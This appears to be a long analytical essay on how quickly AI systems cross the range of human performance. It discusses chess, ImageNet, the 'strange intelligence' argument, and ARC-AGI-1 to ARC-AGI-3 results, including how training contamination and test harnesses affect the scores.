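The case studies, most of which appeared three years later, fit this idea better than his example does. Chess programs reached beginner level almost immediately, then took 49 years to pass the best players. Image classifiers remained below untrained people, who had been recognising objects all their lives, for over 14 years, then took three years to pass a trained annotator. This is the pattern to expect if weak humans are terrible at chess but already excellent at seeing. However, the evidence comes mainly from one visual task, whose ceiling for human performance may be too low.

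Alexander also considered that a machine in the human range might be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than any driver and didn't get lost, but coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. He thought this was true, but was surprised that such different abilities so often averaged out to within the human range. A reader of the essay offered a good explanation: people organise contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like spreadsheet calculations. If researchers mostly study tasks where the two are close, they will find many machines in the human range, however uneven the machines' abilities are.

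Alexander favoured the explanation that people are so far above other animals that even the differences among people are enormous. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that gained points at a steady rate would reach chimpanzee level early and spend most of its time between the village idiot and Einstein. As weak support, he cited a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. He thought this range of 450 was about as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's, but his own figures for chimpanzees, 275 to 500, make that gap at least 550. He might still be right about intelligence, since brains of the same size can work very differently.

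If evolution took humans that far beyond chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, so a wide human range would not necessarily mean slow progress. Alexander compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

Two of the four ideas explain the slow crossings well. The idea that abilities are uneven does so once the choice of contests accounts for Alexander's surprise. The idea that people are bad at tasks their brains didn't evolve for also does, though driving remains a problem for it. The zoological scale would also explain the crossings, but its only support is a rough comparison of brain sizes. The idea about mutations answers the argument from similar brains but doesn't explain why the crossings took so long.

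### Whether old chess programs are a fair guide

A defender of the narrow-range claim can object that programmers built each of these systems by hand for one task, and that a machine with general intelligence might cross the range much faster. AI Impacts concedes that general intelligence may behave differently and that most of its best-documented cases are board games.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, illustrates the objection. It taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself and passed the best humans within hours. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a later defence of the wide range, responds by measuring from the first program of any kind to reach the level of a weak human, decades before AlphaZero. This is the right measure of how long a field takes to cross the range. But the piece concedes that AlphaZero's rapid progress through self-play may be more relevant to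 forecasting how quickly more powerful systems will cross it.

StarCraft is a similar case. DeepMind and the game's maker announced their project in November 2016, according to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, and AlphaStar beat MaNa about two years later. Eighteen of the twenty years had passed before the project began. Learned systems also crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet. The objection is therefore partly right, and decades of hand-built programs are a poor guide to how many years a learning system needs.

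General language models crossed the human range on MATH and GPQA Diamond in a few years. But developers put far more money and computing power into them than into chess programs, and nobody has separated the effect of generality from the effect of the extra resources.

Even in chess, the time programs took to cross the human range reflects both better algorithms and faster computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of the program Stockfish and attributed 30–50% of the rating gains to computing power and the rest to algorithms. If the same split held in earlier decades, programmers with modern computers in 1957 would have crossed the range sooner, but at least half of the rating gains would still have had to come from improving their programs.

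AI Impacts has a better answer, which doesn't depend on the number of years. If AI starts to improve itself, every stage may become shorter, but the time spent within the human range should still be long or short relative to the time spent below it. Chess programs spent almost no time below beginner level and half a century between beginner and champion level. If the whole process were a hundred times faster, that half-century would become six months, but the proportions would be the same. On ImageNet, however, the same comparison favours the narrow-range claim, because AI spent over 14 years below the level of untrained people and three years within their range.

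### Strange intelligence

Both sides of this argument assume that it makes sense to place a machine on a line from weak humans to strong ones. Grace (2015) had doubts about that as well, and observed in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, then by the time it has all the human skills, many of them will be far past human level. Computers had already reached that point in arithmetic. Such an uneven profile, with abilities far above people on some tasks and below them on others, is often called "jagged".

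The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel draw a stronger conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They argue that there is no single line along which to rank intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are very many goals and environments, and a being can be good at some and very bad at others. To turn this into one number, somebody has to list the kinds of task and decide how much each counts. Two researchers could do this in equally reasonable ways and rank the same systems differently.

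Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. People learn languages easily but are bad at abstract logic, have little working memory and forget what they learn. A dolphin could design a test of general intelligence that included echolocation, and every person would fail it. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant systems" that surpass people in some respects but struggle with things most adults find basic, such as counting. Schneider warns against waiting for an AI that resembles a normal human as a sign that superintelligence is near, because that stage may never come.

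Schwitzgebel had given a reason to expect such profiles in a blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), which credits the idea of strange intelligence to Chilson. The world is too complicated for any finite mind to handle in full, so every mind takes shortcuts. Machines are structured differently from brains, so they will take different shortcuts, which succeed and fail in different places. AlphaGo played moves against Lee Sedol that no skilled human would have made, and some of them helped it win. In the game it lost, it made mistakes typical of simple programs.

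The 2026 paper's main example is image classifiers. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program mislabels it. Critics took this as proof that the programs had never learned what the objects were, but in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that such a mistake reveals a blind spot, and that people have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool almost everyone, but people don't generally treat this as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

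So neither one success nor one failure, however silly, shows how much general ability a system has. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but in people those scores may come with wider abilities that the models lack. Failures across many unrelated tasks would still be evidence against a system's generality, which depends on how many goals it can achieve.

Every scale involves some arbitrary choices, but they don't matter if all reasonable scales rank one system above another. We can tell that GPT-6 is more capable than GPT-3.5, for example, without agreeing on how to weight different tasks. The argument against a single scale is therefore strong only when a system is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, as AI models usually have been relative to people. These mixed results help explain why philosophers can disagree about the same models. The day before Chilson and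 Schwitzgebel finished their paper, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) noted that Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues had answered yes.

It is harder to say how uneven the best models still are. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can usually explain their own proofs, so this looks like a superhuman ability to prove theorems alongside a subhuman ability to explain them. But perhaps this proof has no short explanation,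 in which case a person would have failed too.

Comparing a model's scores on different benchmarks can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. The second test may be harder for everyone. Only human baselines on both tests would show whether the model is further ahead of people on one than on the other.

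### What each view predicts for a new benchmark

Suppose researchers publish a new benchmark with a careful human baseline, and the best model scores below the weakest person. On the narrow-range claim, models may take a long time to match that person but should pass the best person soon afterwards. On the wide-range view, models should spend a long time between the two, overtaking average people well before experts. The strange-intelligence view is compatible with models taking any length of time to cross the human range, whether three years or forty.

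If there is no single human range, a model and a person with the same total score should succeed on different questions, and the model should miss some that nearly everyone answers while solving some that hardly anyone can. On the simplest version of the wide-range view, models find the same questions hard as people do, so a model with an average score should make roughly the same mistakes as an average person. Checking this requires published results for each question, because a total score in the middle of the human range is consistent with both views. OpenAI's o1, for instance, was much stronger on GPQA Diamond's physics questions than its total score suggests, and weaker on the chemistry ones.

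The views also imply different results for a single model tested on many benchmarks at one date. If the human range is narrow, the model should score within it on few benchmarks. If there is one wide range, the model should score within it on most benchmarks and stay there for years. If there is no single range, the model should score far above people on some benchmarks and below them on others, and its position on one benchmark should be a poor guide to its position on the next. How closely abilities correlate in practice is a statistical question, and the answer could lie anywhere between one common ability and none.

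Someone can believe both that the human range is wide on each benchmark and that no common range connects the benchmarks. In that case, the long time AI took to cross the human range in chess and Go would have no bearing on how long models will take to get from average to outstanding at research. AI Impacts can draw a general lesson from its cases only if the tasks are connected in some way.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some things as long as machines and brains have different architectures. A long enough record could refute this prediction if it came to include a model that beat the best people at every task anyone could devise. Such a model would also be ahead of people on any scale, however the tasks were weighted.

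## ARC-AGI-1: five years below the human range, then a jump

François Chollet, a Google researcher, published the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in November 2019. AI models scored below the human range for five years, until o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, jumped from below that range to above the average person's score.

### The puzzles and the idea behind them

Each puzzle has a hidden rule and a few examples of it, most often three. Each example is a pair of grids, one before and one after the rule is applied. The solver sees the first grid of a new pair and has to draw the second. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer with even one wrong cell is marked wrong, but the current rules allow a second attempt.

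*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) describes a typical puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format. Each input grid has several coloured objects on an empty background. The output grid is the same size but is missing two of the objects, the highest and the lowest. A solver might first suspect that the smallest objects disappear, but that rule fails on at least one of the worked examples. One participant described the correct rule as, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." On the new grid, the solver deletes those two objects and copies everything else.

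Chollet (2019) designed the test around the difference between having a skill and acquiring one. In his view, skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce as much of it as they like with training data or hand-written knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up a new skill from little experience, so a test of it has to limit how much test-takers can prepare. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so practising on one should help little with the next. The puzzles also require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of distinct objects. Children have this knowledge by about age four.

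This is also why he wanted puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. A machine that fails a law exam may not know the law. If it fails a puzzle that an untrained adult solves in a few minutes, missing knowledge is a much less likely reason, and the machine probably has trouble learning a rule from a few examples. But Chollet chose this kind of puzzle partly because he expected machines to fail at it, so the low early scores show that such tasks exist but are little evidence of how common they are.

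### What people score

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, 400 harder public evaluation puzzles, and two hidden sets of 100. Competitions use the "private" set, and testers of commercial models use the "semi-private" one. The main human study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), covers only the public puzzles. It tested 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Most got five random puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit. About ten people tried each puzzle.

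| Attempts allowed | Average on public training set | Average on public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 76.2% | 64.2% |

Selected people do much better. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set when it was new. Together they solved every puzzle. In the crowd study, 98.8% of the public puzzles were solved by at least one person, but that figure combines results from different people and is not any individual's score.

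The crowd average probably understates what ordinary adults can do when they try. LeGris and colleagues paid participants $10, and a correct answer could add at most $1. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles dropped out before finishing. The average is 55.9% if the dropouts would have failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they would have solved them all. The researchers describe the result as what a paid internet worker will typically do at that rate of pay. The private puzzles seem to be harder than the public ones, though, so the same crowd might have scored lower on those.

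The weakest adults must also score well below the 60% average, but we can't tell from this study how far below. One in six participants solved none of the evaluation puzzles they tried, and one in three solved all of them, but five puzzles are too few to measure a person's ability. Someone who can solve 30% of such puzzles will still miss all five about one time in six.

### From 0% to 87.5%

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner's program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the worked examples. It solved 20% of the private set, and no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. This brute-force method dominated for three more years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores below come from Chollet and colleagues' 2024 report and from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the competitions.

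| Date | System | Score | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | public evaluation |
| 2020 | Best competition entry | 20% | private |
| 2023 | Best competition entry | 33% | private |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | semi-private |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | semi-private |
| November 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | private |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | semi-private |
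| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | semi-private |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, low effort | 41% | semi-private |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | semi-private |

Simple methods could solve more puzzles than the scores of single entries suggest. The 2020 competition entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, although none solved more than 20% alone, and all the teams behind those solutions used some kind of brute-force search. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the test, because it rewards computing power on almost half of the puzzles. By the end of 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute competition programs could reach 81% on the private set. A language model that scored 5% in 2024 was therefore far behind both ordinary people and the search programs of 2020.

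o3-preview's results appeared in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI never sold this version, so its cost is an estimate, and ARC Prize has revised it twice. At the price of a later OpenAI model, the 75.7% run cost about $26 per puzzle and the 87.5% run about $4,560. Chollet and colleagues had earlier put the figures at $200 and $20,000. ARC Prize estimated that a person would do the same work for about $5 per puzzle. That may be too low, because $5 is also the bonus it paid for each correct answer when it tested puzzles for the next version, on top of at least $115 for attending. The crowd workers cost LeGris and colleagues only about $2 per puzzle. On any of these estimates, people were much cheaper than o3-preview.

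The o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model and scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports a score of 53% at medium effort, with seven unanswered puzzles counted as wrong. If the model had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, about the crowd's average with two attempts. At high effort, it answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned that these were probably the easier ones.

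Public models caught up with the preview within a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% in November 2025 at 49 cents per puzzle, and its more expensive Deep Think version scored 87.5%, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). By September 2026, *PotARCin* (2026) described the test as nearly saturated, and ARC Prize had moved its competitions to newer versions.

### Explanations for the wait and the jump

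Chollet's explanation is that language models before OpenAI's "o" series could not combine what they knew in new ways while working on a problem. He pictures a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, it fetches the program that fits best and runs it. This works on tasks that resemble the training data, but each ARC puzzle needs a program that nobody has written before, and making the model bigger only enlarges the store. He thinks o3 avoids this limit by building a new program for each puzzle. It produces many chains of reasoning, each in effect a set of plain-language instructions, and some kind of evaluator picks out the promising ones. Chollet presented the details as speculation.

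Results from before o3 support the general idea. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet GPT-4o scored only 5%. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt then had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the worked examples and had the model debug the best ones. This raised the score to 43%. The model hadn't changed, so it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

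Competition teams made similar gains with test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on a puzzle's worked examples before answering. The winning team of 2024 scored 53.5% this way. Chollet and colleagues write that no system predicting the answer grid with a fixed model had scored above 11%, but their own leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% with simple prompting. Both figures are far below the winning team's score.

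Chollet's account explains the difference between o1 and o3 less well. o1-preview was already a reasoning model, yet it scored only 18%, so something else must have improved. Chollet proposes guided search, but this is a guess, since OpenAI hadn't published how o3 worked.

A rival explanation is the puzzles' format. People see a picture, while models usually receive the grid as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. An object that is obvious in the picture is spread across several lines of text. This may have kept models below the human range for longer, but it can't explain the jump, because o3-preview was a text-only model and read the same digits. Pictures would probably have made things worse. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the 480 ConceptARC puzzles as digits, it solved 77% at medium effort. Given pictures, it solved 6%, or 29% if it could also write code to analyse them.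 People who saw the pictures solved 73%. The models often couldn't tell how large the grid in the picture was.

Training on the public puzzles is harder to dismiss. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The set is meant for training, and competition teams used it too. But by Chollet's own reasoning, practice can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalize, and the crowd workers had only a tutorial with one puzzle. OpenAI didn't train the released o3 directly on the puzzles, and that model scored 23 to 35 points lower than the cheaper o3-preview run. Some of the drop may be due to the missing practice, but nobody can say how much, because the released o3 was also a different model with less computing power and was tuned for chat.

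Results from a much smaller system suggest that practice on ARC puzzles can raise scores a lot. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small neural network from scratch on only ARC puzzles. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, it solved 44% of the public evaluation set, more than many language models. A score in the forties therefore doesn't require broad intelligence. The training included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not their answers, so the result also fits Chollet's view that a system has to adapt to each new puzzle.

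The last possible explanation is that o3-preview made so many attempts that some were bound to succeed. ARC Prize's figures allow a rough check. o3-preview wrote about 56,000 tokens (word fragments) per sample in both runs, so the more expensive run differed in the number of samples, not their length. With six samples per puzzle, or about 335,000 tokens, it scored 75.7%. Taking 1,024 samples added 12 points. Greenblatt's method scored 43% with roughly 8,000 programs per puzzle, which would total about 400,000 tokens even if each program had only 50. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's approach would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. Sampling therefore explains the last part of o3-preview's score but not most of the jump. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 75% for 49 cents also suggests that huge numbers of samples weren't necessary.

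The remaining explanations for the jump are better adaptation to new puzzles and practice on old ones. O3-preview's results can't distinguish between them. Comparing o3-preview with the same model without the ARC training, at the same cost, would do so, but ARC Prize had not tested such a model when it published the results.

One defence of the narrow-range claim is that models have a lot of knowledge but reason poorly. The five years below the human range fit that defence well, since GPT-4o failed at puzzles that need almost no knowledge. The jump counts against the defence if o3-preview succeeded by adapting to new puzzles, but a defender can still attribute the score to knowledge if the model succeeded largely because it had seen 300 similar puzzles.

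A human-level score also doesn't mean that a model solves the puzzles as people do. Beger and colleagues asked models and people to state the rule they had found, and the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often. For the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit all the worked examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. A person would be unlikely to think of it, because colours have no order until someone replaces them with numbers. o3-preview also made odd errors. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed on about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, which ARC Prize describes as straightforward for people. The strange-intelligence view predicts such mismatches.

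### Time below and inside the range

AI stayed below the human range for five years and one month, if the crowd's average is taken as the bottom of that range. The fairest comparison uses the public evaluation set with two attempts, on which people averaged 60.2%. One research team's system scored 62.8% on that set in 2024 but only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles. The organisers treat a gap of more than ten points as a sign that a system was tuned to the public puzzles. o3-preview was the first to pass the crowd convincingly, scoring 82.8% in its cheaper run.

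If that average is the only human reference point, models spent no measurable time at human level, because one release took them from well below it to well above it. Models took longer to reach the two testers' 97–98%. Gemini 3 Deep Think was still about ten points short in November 2025, 11 months after o3-preview. If the near-saturation that *PotARCin* describes means the testers' level, models reached it within 21 months of o3-preview.

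Both calculations start from an average person's score. Starting from a weak solver's score could give a very different result. If some adults can solve only one puzzle in five, the brute-force program of 2020 was already within the human range, and AI was still within it more than five years later. General language models would still have moved through the range quickly. o1-preview was close to the one-in-five level in September 2024, and three months later o3-preview was ten points below the best people tested.

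## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: whether the test setup explains the lag

ARC Prize followed ARC-AGI-1 with two harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The best models at first scored near zero on each. A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the test setup kept it from using an ability it had. On ARC-AGI-3, the dispute is mostly about the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

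### Harder puzzles in the same format

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of coloured grids as ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues removed the puzzles that brute-force programs had solved in 2020 and wrote new ones that combine several rules. In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects and fits each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes along one side of the grid, chosen according to a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. Models struggled particularly when a shape stood for something else, as in a puzzle where a coloured rectangle with two holes gives the colour for other shapes with two holes. People took 2.7 minutes on average to solve a puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1.

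To check that people could solve the puzzles, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in San Diego. A puzzle qualified only if at least two people solved all or part of it within two attempts.

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists the human score as 100%, but no individual seems to have scored that. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the average score at 53% or lower, because an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private puzzle solved it. ARC Prize has elsewhere given an average of 60%. People might have scored higher if they had persisted with difficult puzzles, but sessions lasted 90 minutes and skipping those puzzles was the quickest way to earn the $5 bonuses for correct answers. Nobody knows what the best person would score, because participants tried only about 33 test grids each.

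| Date | System | Score | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | semi-private |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24.03% | private |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | semi-private |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | 52.9% | semi-private |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | 75% | public |
| December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% | private |

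Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so o3's 3% was effectively zero. Seven months later, models were close to the average tester. According to Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had the best verified score of any commercial model when ARC Prize reviewed the year. GPT-5.2 overtook it the same month at $1.90 per puzzle. The startup Poetiq then rewrote the prompts and code around GPT-5.2 and reached 75%, a gain of 22 points, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize balanced the puzzle sets so that scores on them should differ by less than a point. The gain therefore probably came from Poetiq's software, unless Poetiq had tuned it to the public puzzles. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%.

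Competition entries face a tighter limit, because they run offline on a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. This may partly explain why the best entry of 2025 scored less than half as much as GPT-5.2. But the budget didn't prevent rapid progress. ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December, and Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize, which EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) says no one had won before.

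High scores on ARC-AGI-2 raise the opposite worry, that the test now overstates models' ability. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The benchmark's makers believe this has happened, deliberately or not. *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report on the next version, describes Gemini 3 Deep Think referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while it worked. ARC uses those numbers for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The model had therefore almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, though we can't tell from this how much that raised its score. As on ARC-AGI-1, a small model trained from scratch could also do fairly well. One with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard.

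### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, for example, players have to discover that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as a picture of a key or green for "go".

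ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. The hidden games are harder and often work differently from the public ones, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable. Anyone building a harness can also study the public games first.

About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It describes the resulting games as "100% solvable by humans", but most people who tried a game didn't finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives full results for the public games, in which people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and two of 14 finished bp35, one of the hardest.

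### How the score works

The score measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses the middle number as the human baseline, or the higher of the two middle numbers if there are two. It divides this baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result to get the level score. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time without losing points.

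Later levels count for more. ARC Prize multiplies the score for level 1 by one, level 2 by two and so on, then divides the total by the sum of these weights. Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
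| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.06 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 47% on this game. Its overall score is the average across all games.

Two caps limit the reward for being faster than people. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 or 67% here, so an agent can't make up for missing the last level by finishing the others faster. Each level's score is also capped, but the sources give different formulas for it. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for these games, reports that the official scorer caps the squared ratio at 1.15. The equation in the technical report caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow about 1.32. The difference affects only levels where the agent beats the human baseline.

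Because the score squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's actions, an agent that finished every level of every game in twice as many actions as people would score only 25%. But a score near zero still means near-total failure. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, about what an agent would get if it matched people on the first level of one in every ten six-level games and completed no other levels.

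A score of 100% is also well above the average person's. The baseline for each level counts only the people who finished it, which on the last level of bp35 was two out of 14. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The original baseline was even stricter because it used the second-best player. ARC Prize switched to the median player in April 2026, after finding that one lucky early choice could decide a score.

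### The same model with different harnesses

The scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard come from hidden games, as do those below unless marked "public". The standard harness gives the model no tools and carries forward only the notes the model writes.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (public: 13.3%) | public: 38.3% with two memory settings |
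| July–August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | public: 100% in NVIDIA's agent system |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% with provider adapter |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% with provider adapter |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% with provider adapter |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

At first, ARC Prize attributed the low scores to the models. In May 2026 it analyzed 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the analysis traced both scores to recurring reasoning errors.

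OpenAI followed up this analysis by studying GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and attributed much of the model's confusion to the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see about 42 screens at most. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, vc33, so even a model that played as efficiently could lose the start of that level from its history before reaching the end.

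OpenAI then turned on two settings it already used in its products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. Together they raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this result with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score appears to come from the harder hidden games, so the comparison doesn't establish that Sol was better.

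GPT-6 Astra's results are better evidence that the test had understated a model's ability. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize ran the model both with the standard harness and with a "provider adapter", which preserves hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. The adapter raised the best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $19,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. The games were hidden, and the adapter gave the model no information about how to play them. The adapter also made the comparison with people fairer, because human testers could remember their reasoning between moves.

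### When the harness helps to play

Some harnesses do much more than preserve a model's memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan moves. This is a good strategy, but it came from people rather than the model. Their score of about 99% also benefited from rerunning low-scoring games with a stronger model and keeping the better result.

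In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) gave Gemini 3.7 Flash game manuals written by GPT-5.6. Flash scored 96.42%, but with the manuals it was no longer learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a high public score can mean little.

NVIDIA's agent system, AVO, is harder to classify. It gives a model lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30% alone, completed all 183 public levels inside AVO and scored 100%. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up code for graphics chips, so it didn't design the system for these games. But the supervisor and coding tools, which human testers didn't have, may have contributed some of the ability. A run on the hidden games would at least show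 whether AVO's success depended on the public ones.

An early experiment by ARC Prize shows that a harness can work well on one game and fail on another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concludes that models can read the grid well enough to play, and that harnesses of this kind are a poor measure of general intelligence. Both conclusions seem right, because Opus 4.6 could carry out a strategy for tr87 with the right support but couldn't do the same on every new game.

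Harness research still helps people get work out of models, and ARC Prize rewards it separately. The 2026 best paper prize went to Alexis Fox and colleagues, who gave a model a full record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, but no one claimed its $700,000 Grand Prize.

In his response to OpenAI, Chollet rejected harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction is reasonable because keeping a model's own thoughts adds no knowledge of the game, while a manual or a ready-made strategy does. Chollet acknowledged that letting providers use different settings could make comparisons between them less equal.

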